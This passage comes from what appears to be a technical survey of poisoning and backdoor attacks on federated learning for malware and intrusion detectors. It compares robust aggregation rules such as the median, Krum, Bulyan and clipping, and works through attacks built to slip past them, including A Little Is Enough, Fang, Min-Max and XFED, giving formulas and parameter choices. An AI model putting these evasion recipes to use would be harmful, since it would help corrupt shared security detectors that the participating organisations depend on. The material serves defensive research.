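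They also propose that the server test each site's model on a common set of examples and investigate any site whose model performs much worse than the others. They expect this to expose an attacker who reverses at least 40% of the labels. But when 20% were reversed, the malicious site's model was still 99.82% accurate, and an attacker who relabels only one rare malware family would lose even less accuracy.

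The server also needs suitable test data. Busnel and Lavaur (2025) write in *Federated Learning and Network Security* that this is often impractical when sites have different data, because building a representative test set would require knowing what each site holds.

The size of the warning signal is uncertain. Muallem and colleagues report a single simulation, and the figure of 84.33% is hard to reconcile with the attack they describe, because a model trained on data with 60% of all labels reversed at random should get most answers wrong. The stability of the joint detector is easier to explain, since two honest sites out of three always hold a majority of the trees.

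### What decides success, and whether the damage fades

Under plain averaging, the attacker's share of the total weight is the clearest predictor of an attack's success. The attack on DÏoT no longer fully succeeded when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected. In Merzouk's experiments, the attack success rate rose from about 64% to almost 100% as the malicious share increased from 10% to 20%.

More poison can make an attack easier to detect. In the DÏoT experiment, a poisoning rate of 20% defeated the clustering filter, but a rate of 30% exposed the affected gateways. Label flipping has a similar trade-off, because a site that flips more labels also makes its own model look worse. The best amount for the attacker depends on what the server checks, which is partly why studies of undefended federations give only a rough idea of the threat to a defended one.

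Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Merzouk measured how long the damage lasts after attackers leave, because both kept the attackers active throughout. Merzouk did track the backdoor's success rate from round to round. It started high, fell during the first 20 rounds as the model learned from honest sites, and then rose again with the attacker still present. Merzouk suggests that an untrained model readily adopts the simple link between trigger and label, loses it as it learns about real traffic, and later learns both.

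Recovery probably depends on the kind of detector. Honest sites with correctly labelled examples can correct a classifier once the attacker leaves, but DÏoT's gateways have no labelled examples. Further training on normal traffic might still make the model forget the Mirai sequences, but that traffic contains nothing that directly marks them as malicious. In a federated forest, the server can delete an excluded site's trees if it recorded which site supplied them, but it can't remove a site's influence from averaged parameters as easily.

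In DÏoT's case, the attacker may not leave at all, because infected devices can keep contaminating the training data until somebody cleans or disconnects them. Once the joint detector accepts Mirai traffic as normal, the household no longer receives the alarm that would have alerted it to the infection.

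## How do robust aggregation rules work, and what do they guarantee?

Most of the attacks described so far worked against plain averaging. Robust aggregation rules replace it, and the server needs only the updates to apply them, not the sites' data.

A small example shows how the main rules differ. Seven sites send updates for one parameter. Five honest sites send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so an ideal rule would return their mean, 1.0. Two attackers each send −10.

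### Why a mean offers no protection

The mean of all seven values is −2.14, so the global model moves in the wrong direction. The attackers could have produced any other mean just as easily. For example, if their two values added up to −12, the mean would be −1.

A single attacker is enough, and weighting the sites differently does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered every rule that multiplies each site's update $V_i$ by a fixed non-zero weight $\lambda_i$ and adds up the results. If site $n$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

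$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Bigr)$$

The honest contributions cancel, leaving only $U$. The server could prevent this by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but it would have to know which site is malicious. The attacker can produce $U$ exactly only if it knows the other updates. Model replacement doesn't use that knowledge, so it only approximates $U$.

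### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value separately for each parameter. In the example, the sorted values are −10, −10, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the median is 0.9. A minority of attackers can shift the median but cannot push it outside the range of the honest values.

The trimmed mean drops the $k$ smallest and $k$ largest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ for the sorted values, the result is

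$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i)}$$

Trimming two values at each end leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.9. Trimming only one value at each end leaves in a −10, and the mean falls to −1.24. The server must therefore trim at least as many values at each end as there are attackers.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much accuracy these rules cost. Suppose each of $n$ sites holds $s$ examples from the same source. For models whose error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, the trimmed mean brings the parameters to within a distance of the best ones that is proportional to

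$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

if one ignores logarithms and the number of parameters. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from $ns$ examples. The first is the price of having attackers. More data at each site reduces it, but more sites do not if the attackers' share stays the same. No rule can improve on the way these two terms depend on $f$, $n$ and $s$. The median has an additional error of order $1/s$, which matters when sites hold few examples. In return, it works under weaker assumptions about the data and needs no estimate of $f$.

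However, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under still weaker assumptions, both rules can have an error $\sqrt{d}$ times the best possible, where $d$ is now the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of a thousand.

Yin and colleagues also tested both rules on handwritten digits, with 2 of 40 machines reversing their labels so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. This was a fairly easy test. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) consider this collection of digits intrinsically robust. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, they reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only this collection and 40% used simplistic attacks.

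### Krum and Multi-Krum

The median and the trimmed mean can discard a site's value for one parameter and keep its value for the next. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, instead selects one site's complete update:

1. The server measures the squared distance between every two updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others. This sum is the update's score.
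3. It uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

In the example, each score covers three neighbours. The values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 all score 0.06, while 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.14. The attackers are close to each other, but two of each attacker's three neighbours are honest, so the attackers score about 235. Krum breaks the three-way tie by choosing the lowest-numbered site.

Two colluding attackers can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One sends −100, which drags the mean of all seven values far from the honest ones, and the other sends −15.83, which equals the resulting mean. The mean of a set of values minimizes the sum of squared distances to them, so the rule selects the second attacker's update. Krum avoids this by leaving distant updates out of the score.

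Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $n$ is the number of sites, so seven sites can tolerate two attackers but not three. It compares every pair of sites' updates across all parameters, so its computation grows with the square of the number of sites. Twenty organisations form only 190 pairs, but 5,000 devices form about 12.5 million.

Krum also discards the updates from all the honest sites it does not select. Multi-Krum keeps more of them by averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example, averaging the three or five lowest-scoring updates gives exactly 1.0. Adding a sixth would include an attacker's update and lower the result to −0.83, so $m$ should not exceed $n-f$.

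Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version, which recalculates the scores after each selection and requires $2f + 2 < n - m$. They left open whether the faster version, which calculates the scores only once, is robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is, long after practitioners had begun to prefer it to Krum.

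### Bulyan

Krum relies on total distance, which can hide a large change to a single parameter. Suppose honest updates have 10,000 parameters, each varying independently by about 0.1 around a common centre. Two honest updates are then about 14.1 apart. If an attacker sends the centre with one parameter shifted by 9, the malicious update is only about 13.5 from each honest one. Krum may well select it, although the shift is 90 times the normal variation.

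*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that this leeway grows at least with the square root of the number of parameters. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, combines the two approaches. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it.

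Some malicious updates may survive the first step, but honest ones outnumber them, so the second step can remove extreme values of individual parameters. This method requires a stricter limit on attackers, $n \ge 4f + 3$. Seven sites can tolerate only one attacker, and the example with two attackers would need eleven. A federation of ten organisations would lose this protection as soon as an attacker compromised a second member.

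### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the sites' models. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, used it in a method called RFA (robust federated aggregation), which weights each site by its share of the data. With $d_i/d$ for that share and $W_i$ for the site's model, as before, the server looks for the $z$ that minimises

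$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i}{d}\,\|z - W_i\|$$

Because the distances are not squared, remote points affect the result much less than they affect a mean. With one parameter and equal weights, the result is the ordinary median, which is 0.9 in the example.

RFA approaches this point through a series of weighted averages. At each step, it divides a site's weight by the site's distance from the current estimate. Starting from the plain mean of −2.14, the estimate moves to −0.52, then 0.33, then 0.70, and further steps bring it towards 0.9. Pillutla and colleagues used three steps, which required three times as much communication as ordinary averaging. In their design, the sites calculate their own weights so the server never sees individual updates, but the method fails if attackers lie about those weights.

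The geometric median tolerates attackers who hold less than half of the total weight, whatever their share of the sites. If the server accepts each site's own count of its examples, an attacker can gain weight here too by overstating its count.

In experiments on handwritten characters and text by Shakespeare, some sites sent updates designed to reverse the average. Ordinary averaging usually diverged, while RFA still converged. When the attackers only corrupted their data, RFA did better than ordinary averaging on a linear model and about as well on two neural networks.

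### Norm clipping and centered clipping

With norm clipping, which already appeared as a defence against enlarged updates, the server sets a cap $M$ and replaces each update $\Delta_i$ with

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|/M)}$$

before averaging. With a cap of 2 in the example, the attackers' values become −2 and the mean is 0.14. A cap of 1.2 gives 0.37, and a lower one would start to shrink honest updates. The attackers still pull the result towards them.

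Norm clipping is one of the few rules here that researchers have tested extensively against backdoors. Sun and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, with one malicious participant among the 30 in each round. About 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. Capping the size of updates at 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. A cap of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model then helped.

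Caps worked less well on other tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a cap reduced backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26% in image classification, but left it at 60 to 70% in three tasks on Reddit comments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that caps and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. A cap that works for one detector may therefore leave another unprotected or make it less accurate.

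Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centered clipping, which limits how far an update may lie from a reference point $v$, usually the previous round's result. With a clipping radius $\tau$, one step gives

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\Bigl(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\Bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is the update of site $i$. If $v$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.5 in the example, the result is 0.83. That is much closer to 1.0 than norm clipping came, because the server starts from a good estimate of what honest sites will send. With a bad starting point it would need several steps.

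### How many attackers each rule tolerates

The limits below are for 20 sites of equal weight.

| Rule | Most attackers tolerated | What the server must set beforehand | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9 | Nothing | $n$ |
| Trimmed mean | 9 | Number of values to trim | Slightly faster than $n$ |
| Krum | 8 | $f$ | $n^2$ |
| Multi-Krum | 8 | $f$ and the number of updates to average | $n^2$ |
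| Bulyan | 4 | $f$ | $n^2$ |
| Geometric median | 9 | Number of steps | $n$ at each step |
| Norm clipping | No fixed number | Cap | $n$ |
| Centered clipping | 2, according to the proof | Clipping radius | $n$ |

The figure for centered clipping is low because the proof covers attackers making up at most 10% of the sites. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise that limit, and in their experiments the rule worked well with 5 attackers among 25 sites.

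Most of these rules work against crude attackers like those in the example. Zhang and colleagues note that Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and RFA can all counter attackers who send random noise or reverse their updates. Attackers who know the rule can keep their updates much closer to the honest values.

### What the theorems promise

A rule that tolerates nine attackers does not give the same result as it would without them. Bareilles and colleagues measure the damage with a robustness coefficient, $\kappa^*$:

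$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\|F - \bar{x}_H\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in H} \|x_i - \bar{x}_H\|^2}$$

Here $F$ is the rule's result, $H$ is the set of honest sites, and $\bar{x}_H$ is the mean of their updates. The fraction is the squared error divided by the variance of the honest updates, and $\kappa^*$ is its largest value over all possible updates and all choices of $H$. In the example, the honest variance is 0.02 and the median differs from the honest mean by 0.1, so the fraction is 0.5. For the plain mean it is 494, and the attackers could make it as large as they like.

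No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. For 20 sites, this minimum is 0.125 with two attackers and 4.5 with nine, so the guarantee becomes weak well before the attackers reach a majority. For seven sites and two attackers, bounds proved by Bareilles and colleagues put the coefficient between 1.5 and 9.7 for Krum and between 2.7 and 7.1 for Multi-Krum with five updates. These ranges overlap, so the proofs do not establish which rule is better in the worst case. Multi-Krum is preferred because it is usually more robust and learns faster in experiments.

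Training can still converge over many rounds if the error in each aggregate is bounded. Blanchard and colleagues proved that with Krum, the model almost surely reaches a region where the slope of the average error is small, so further training would change it little. Neural networks have many such regions, and the theorem does not guarantee that the model reaches a particularly good one.

The proof also requires honest updates to agree closely. With seven sites and two attackers, the true slope must be more than seven times as large as the typical random error in a site's update. Sites can reduce that error by using more examples per update, but halving it takes four times as many. Near a minimum, the slope approaches zero, so the condition eventually fails. Attackers can then exploit the remaining random error.

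Most of these theorems share three assumptions that a security federation may not meet:

- **Similar data.** The proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assume that all honest sites draw their examples from the same source. So does the convergence proof for RFA. A bank and a university network see different traffic.
- **A known limit on attackers.** The server has to choose $f$, or the number of values to trim, without knowing how many sites an intruder controls. If it guesses too low, the guarantee lapses, and if it guesses too high, it discards honest information.
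- **An honest majority in every round.** When a server selects devices at random, it may by chance draw too many malicious ones. If a quarter of all devices are corrupt, the proof by Pillutla and colleagues needs about 700 devices per round to hold with 99% probability over 3.3 million rounds.

Robust aggregation rules may fail even when all sites have identical data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier, with no attackers present, on a collection in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the classifier learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy. Most updates in a round reflected those two digits, so the rules treated the other updates as outliers. Malware collections have a similar imbalance, with a few large families and hundreds of tiny ones.

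Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that any rule that ignores what each site sent in earlier rounds can end up with a permanent error, because small biases hidden in normal variation add up. They recommend that each site send a running average of its recent updates, which partly cancels out random differences and makes a persistent bias easier to see.

### Why convergence does not rule out a backdoor

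The convergence theorems concern the honest sites' average error, and a backdoor may hardly affect it. Let $p$ be the share of one malware family in their data. The average error is then

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{rest}} + p\,L_{\text{family}}$$

If the family makes up 0.1% of the data and a backdoor raises the error on it by 5, the average error rises by only 0.005. A theorem that guarantees an average close to the minimum allows a change of this size. If no honest site holds the family, $p$ is zero and the average does not change, so a model with the backdoor meets the guarantee as well as one without it.

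A robust rule may still block a particular backdoor. If five honest sites leave a weight unchanged, the median of all seven updates to it is zero whatever the two attackers send. But honest updates vary for parameters that many features share, so the attackers can repeatedly shift the median of those updates within the honest range. With Krum, they may get a complete malicious update accepted if its total distance from the others looks normal.

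The median can also block honest corrections. If only two of seven honest sites have samples of a new family and try to raise its weight, the median remains zero and the joint detector does not learn from them, even though the sites joined the federation to share such knowledge.

### Certified defences

A certified defence guarantees that no attack within a stated limit could have changed the model's answer to an individual input, such as a file. This addresses backdoors more directly than a statement about average error does. CRFL and FLCert are two such defences in the survey by Khan and colleagues.

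CRFL clips the global model's parameters and adds random noise to them. This certifies that backdoors up to a limited magnitude cannot change the model's predictions. More noise can extend the certificates to larger backdoors, but it also makes the detector less accurate.

FLCert divides the sites into groups, trains a separate global model for each group and classifies each input by majority vote. A malicious site can corrupt only its own group's model. Suppose 21 sites form seven groups, and six of the seven models label a file malicious. Two attackers can change at most two votes, leaving a four-to-three majority. The certificate for this file therefore covers two attackers but not three.

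Even a unanimous vote among seven models protects against only three attackers. Using more groups could protect against more, but each model would then be trained on data from fewer sites and would probably be less accurate. With one site per group, the sites would train separately and combine only their models' votes. This makes the method better suited to thousands of devices than to 20 organisations.

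A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If only two of the 21 sites have samples of a rare family, at most two of the seven models can learn it from those samples. The other five may well label the family benign, and the server would then certify that one attacker could not change this wrong answer.

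## How do attackers defeat robust aggregation?

Robust aggregation rules discard or shrink updates that lie far from the others. Attackers can get past them by staying within the spread of honest updates and pushing the model in the same direction every round. Random differences between honest sites tend to cancel out over time, while the attackers' small shifts add up.

In the seven-site example, the honest updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.0. Suppose both attackers send 0.8, the lowest honest value, instead of −10.

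| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean, two values dropped at each end | 0.90 |
| Multi-Krum, five updates averaged | 0.86 |
| Krum | 0.80 |

The median and the trimmed mean also gave 0.9 when the attackers sent −10, so the attackers lose nothing against these two rules by sending 0.8 instead, and the server can no longer tell them from the honest site that sent 0.8. Krum does worse than before because it now selects 0.8. The three copies of 0.8 are one another's nearest neighbours and score 0.01, while the next best value scores 0.03. The plain mean comes closest to 1.0 because it keeps all five honest values.

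While the honest sites agree that the parameter should rise, a shortfall of this size only slows training. But late in training, honest updates scatter around zero. If every value in the example were 0.9 lower, the honest mean would be 0.1 and both attackers would send −0.1. Under the median, the aggregate would then be zero and the parameter would stop moving, whereas Krum would select −0.1 and move it backwards.

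*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, a 2021 paper of that title, gives a common form for two of the best-known attacks, and it fits several others too:

$$u = \bar{x}_H + \gamma\,p$$

Here $u$ is the malicious update, $\bar{x}_H$ is the mean of the honest updates or the attackers' estimate of it, $p$ is a harmful direction, and $\gamma$ determines how far the attackers move $u$ in that direction. The attacks differ mainly in how the attackers choose $p$ and $\gamma$ and what they must know to do so.

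### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, measure the room for manoeuvre in standard deviations. If honest values of parameter $j$ have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, every attacker sends

$$u_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j$$

or the same shift upwards. The attackers want the largest $z$ at which their value is still likely to become the median. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, the limit is the largest $z$ for which

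$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n-f}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. With 50 sites and 12 attackers, a majority is 26, so the attackers need 14 of the 38 honest sites to lie even further out than they do. The outermost 14 of 38 values in a normal distribution begin about 0.34 standard deviations from the mean, and that is the allowed shift. A looser formula in the paper's first version gives 0.58.

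The attackers do not need to see honest updates or know the aggregation rule. They train honestly on their own data and use the results to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. This works if their data resemble everyone else's and the update values are roughly normally distributed.

In one experiment, a fifth of 51 sites shifted every parameter by one standard deviation while training a classifier for small colour photographs. The classifier lost 66% of its normal accuracy with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with the trimmed mean, but only 28% with plain averaging, which diluted the shift. One standard deviation is more than three times the calculated limit for that many attackers. When Zhang and colleagues used the limit on the same photographs, accuracy averaged 70.1% across the defences they tested, against 71.2% without an attack. On handwritten digits, it fell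 from 95.1% to 57.6%. They concluded that attackers have to adjust the size of the shift, $z$, by hand for each task.

Planting a backdoor took much smaller shifts. Baruch and colleagues trained a model to recognise a trigger pattern while keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest sites' mean. With 12 attackers among 51 sites, the backdoor in a photograph classifier worked on 95% of triggered images under Krum, 84% under Bulyan and 81% under the trimmed mean. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, which someone training a new model might not recognise as damage. The backdoor worked on only 7% of triggered images under plain averaging, but plain averaging doesn't solve the problem, because a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier worked every time under it when the attackers allowed themselves larger shifts.

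A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail outside the conditions they assume. The attack doesn't disprove the theorems, but ordinary training eventually violates the condition on random error that Krum's proof requires.

### Turning the model around

Proofs for robust rules typically limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that this is not enough. If the honest mean is small, an aggregate close to it can still point the opposite way. Training makes progress only if the inner product of the two is positive, which means that they broadly agree in direction. To make it negative, each attacker sends a reversed copy of the honest mean:

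$$u = -\varepsilon\,\bar{x}_H = -\frac{\varepsilon}{n-f}\sum_{i \in H} x_i$$

The best $\varepsilon$ depends on the rule. Against the median, it should be large enough to put every false value beyond the honest ones. If three honest sites send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1 although the honest mean is 0.1. Krum would discard such distant values, so $\varepsilon$ should be small against it. In another example from the paper, six honest sites send values from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the attackers' values are so close to one another.

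This inner product manipulation becomes easier as training converges. Xie and colleagues proved that 12 attackers among 25 sites can reverse the median once the honest mean is below about 0.29 standard deviations in every parameter. In experiments with 25 sites, 12 attackers defeated the median and 11 defeated Krum. These are the largest numbers that each rule is supposed to tolerate, so the experiments provide little evidence about a federation with one or two attackers.

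The attack also helps explain why the same rules had passed earlier tests. Yin and colleagues had reversed the labels at some sites, which probably produced false values on both sides of the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues had used a very large reversed update, the kind Krum discards. Attackers who choose their values deliberately would avoid both mistakes, but they need a good estimate of the honest mean.

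### Fitting the update to the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues published attacks in 2020 that exploit knowledge of the aggregation rule. In the version for Krum, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the colluding sites first train honestly and use the results to estimate whether each parameter is about to rise or fall. With $s$ for the list of these signs and $G_{t-1}$ for the current global model, they build a false model

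$$W = G_{t-1} - \lambda\,s$$

They then run Krum themselves on their honest models and the false one, adjusting $\lambda$ until Krum selects the false model. If the search fails, they add more copies of the false model, because Krum favours models with close neighbours. The colluders need one another's data and updates. Ideally they also know the server's rule, but otherwise they have to assume one. In one measurement, the search made a round of training take 97 times as long as normal.

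Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed two attacks in 2021 that need no knowledge of the rule. Both take the honest mean, choose a direction such as its reverse, and go as far as a limit on distance allows. In Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_{i \in H}\|u - x_i\| \le \max_{i,k \in H}\|x_i - x_k\|$$

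Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances to what some honest site already has:

$$\sum_{i \in H}\|u - x_i\|^2 \le \max_{k \in H}\sum_{i \in H}\|x_k - x_i\|^2$$

In the seven-site example, both conditions let the attackers go as low as 0.8. They can calculate the limits from all the honest updates or estimate them from the results of honest training at their own sites.

These limits leave attackers far more room in a real model. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, honest updates lie about 14.1 from one another but only about 10 from their mean. A malicious update can also lie about 10 from the mean without its distance looking unusual. The honest deviations point in unrelated directions and largely cancel when the server averages them, but colluding attackers can all deviate in the same direction.

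Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, DnC (divide-and-conquer), looks for this common direction. The server picks a random subset of parameters, subtracts the mean, and finds the direction in which the updates differ most. It then removes the updates furthest out along that direction. In the example with 10,000 parameters, honest updates vary by only about 0.1 along the attackers' direction, so a malicious update 10 away stands out. DnC has no such advantage with a single parameter, and in the seven-site example it would discard the honest values 1.1 and 1.2 and return 0.86.

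### Persistence without coordination

PoisonedFL, an attack published in 2025, keeps its malicious updates consistent over many rounds so that their effects add up. After 100 rounds, pushes in a constant direction have moved the model a hundred times as far as in one round, while pushes in random directions largely cancel out and have typically moved it only ten times as far. According to *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), PoisonedFL uses fake participants that the attacker adds to the federation, so checks on who may join could stop it.

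XFED itself needs neither fake participants nor communication between attackers. The same malware runs at each compromised site and sees only that site's data and the global models that the server sends out. It trains an honest model $W_a$ and then submits

$$W_a - \mu\,\frac{W_a}{\|W_a\|}, \qquad \mu = \|\text{med} + \lambda\,\text{mad}\|$$

The malware estimates the permitted distance $\mu$ from past changes in the global model. For each parameter, "med" is the median of those changes and "mad" is their typical deviation from that median. Mouri and colleagues argue that, after enough rounds, the changes are about as large as the differences between honest models. They set $\lambda$ to 4. The malware pushes in the direction opposite to the site's own model, which pulls all parameters towards zero. Since every site starts the round from the same global model, separate attackers push in almost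 the same direction without coordinating.

Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with earlier attacks on several tasks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a classifier of colour photographs lost when 10 of the 50 sites were malicious. The FLAME defence groups updates by direction, caps their size and adds noise. With FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point the same way as its own update.

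| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Fang | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 38.9 | 22.1 | 72.2 | 62.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 18.8 | 20.5 | 34.6 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 38.6 | 16.0 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 22.4 | 20.6 | 12.6 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 62.2 | 28.4 | Not tested | 8.9 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 8.7 | 7.7 | Not tested | 6.1 | 8.8 |

XFED needed the least information of the attacks and did substantial damage to every rule except FLTrust, though it was not always the strongest attack. On handwritten digits, 5% malicious sites were enough to break five of the defences, including FLAME. FLTrust's resilience depends on the server's own data. On purchase records, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the server's examples became less representative.

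### How the defences compare

The broadest comparison is FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on two image collections, with two training procedures and with data divided evenly or unevenly among the sites, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table shows average accuracy under eight model-poisoning attacks that aim to degrade the model, and average attack success for seven targeted attacks (six backdoor attacks and one label-flipping attack). Both averages include all the training procedures and data divisions.

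| Defence | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
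| Centered clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs. No defence withstood both degradation and targeted attacks on both collections. FLTrust nearly did on digits but let through almost half of the targeted attacks on photographs. DnC preserved accuracy well but often missed backdoors on digits. FLAME was the most balanced, although XFED later defeated it. The trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median did worse than plain averaging against degradation attacks on digits.

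Crude attacks remained dangerous. On photographs, random noise reduced average accuracy to 50.3% and the Fang attack reduced it to 50.5%, while the stealthier Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks each left it at 65.7%. Stealth limits the harm an attacker can do, and several of the 17 defences cannot cope with large disturbances, so this average does not show which attack would most damage a particular defence.

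Careful attacks did much more damage when data was uneven across sites. With one of the training procedures, average accuracy on digits under the Min-Max attack was 87.2% when all sites had similar data and 27.6% when they did not. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, it fell from 88.7% to 31.6%. Without an attack, uneven data reduced accuracy only from 96.9% to 93.7%.

The low success rates against Multi-Krum and Bulyan do not cover backdoors planted with A Little Is Enough, because the benchmark used that attack only to degrade models. When Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor using updates that stayed within the spread of honest ones, Krum and Bulyan failed to stop it. A defence that stops ordinary backdoors may therefore fail against an attacker who accounts for how it works.

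### How defenders have responded

One response is to reduce the spread of honest sites' updates. Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each site send a running average of its updates. If the average keeps 90% of its previous value each round and takes 10% from the new update, independent random errors shrink to about 23% of their original size. Attackers who want to stay inconspicuous can then deviate less than a quarter as far. But lasting differences between sites' data do not shrink, and centered clipping, which also uses information from earlier rounds, did only slightly better than plain averaging in the benchmark.

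The server can also track each site's updates over time. FLDetector, which Khan and colleagues examine, predicts a site's next update from its previous one and from how the global model has changed. It compares the prediction with the update the site sends, groups the sites by their average error over recent rounds, and removes the group with the larger errors. This requires sites that take part regularly, so it suits organisations better than phones. Attackers that behave steadily might also be easy to predict, which would help them avoid removal.

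Combined filters such as FLAME and DnC check for several signs of manipulation or for coordinated deviations that simple distance measures miss. Their benchmark results justify the extra effort, but each additional check gives attackers a known limit to stay within. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend testing every defence against the strongest published attacks and an attack designed specifically for it. They consider the choice of attack one of the most crucial parts of an evaluation, and designed their own attack against FLDetector.

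### What this means for security data

Experiments with these attacks mostly used images. Mouri and colleagues added purchase records and motion-sensor data, but no malware or network traffic. Rey and colleagues came closer with a detector for infected smart devices, in a test where malicious sites reversed and enlarged their updates. This is inner product manipulation with a large $\varepsilon$, except that each attacker reverses its own update rather than the honest mean. Robust rules helped considerably, as expected against such large changes. The test does not show how well the detector would withstand smaller, carefully chosen changes.

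Malware data could make careful attacks harder because some features may be absent from every honest site's files. If all the honest sites leave such a feature's weight unchanged, the standard deviation for that weight is zero and A Little Is Enough allows no shift at all. The attackers would have to alter parameters that many features share instead. In other respects, security data should make attacks easier, because the benchmark's results on uneven data suggest that differences between networks make malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones.

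## How can an unusual honest site be told from a malicious one?

Robust aggregation rules treat distance from the majority as a warning sign, but in security that distance often has an innocent cause. A factory, a bank and a university run different devices and protocols and attract different attackers. *Federated Learning as enabler for Collaborative Security between not Fully-Trusting Distributed Parties* (Lavaur, Costé and colleagues) states that a model trained for industrial systems is typically useless for monitoring IT systems. Similarly, *Generalizing intrusion detection for heterogeneous networks* (2022) states that detectors built on one network's data usually do poorly on others. The differences can be extreme among smart devices, where some sites may hold only attack traffic and others only normal traffic, according to *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection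 system* (Thein, Shiraishi and Morii, 2024).

New threats also reach sites at different times. The first site hit by new malware is the only one whose update can help the others detect it, but that update looks like an outlier because no other site has seen the malware yet.

### The first site to meet a new family

Suppose all seven sites in a federation are honest, and one has met a new malware family. The relevant weight in the detector is zero and should rise to 3. The affected site sends an update of +3, while the other six have no samples and send 0. The mean of these updates is 0.43. If the affected site keeps pulling the weight towards 3, averaging takes the weight past 1.5 in the fifth round. The median and the trimmed mean are zero in every round.

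The next table shows how many sites must meet the family before each rule responds in the first round.

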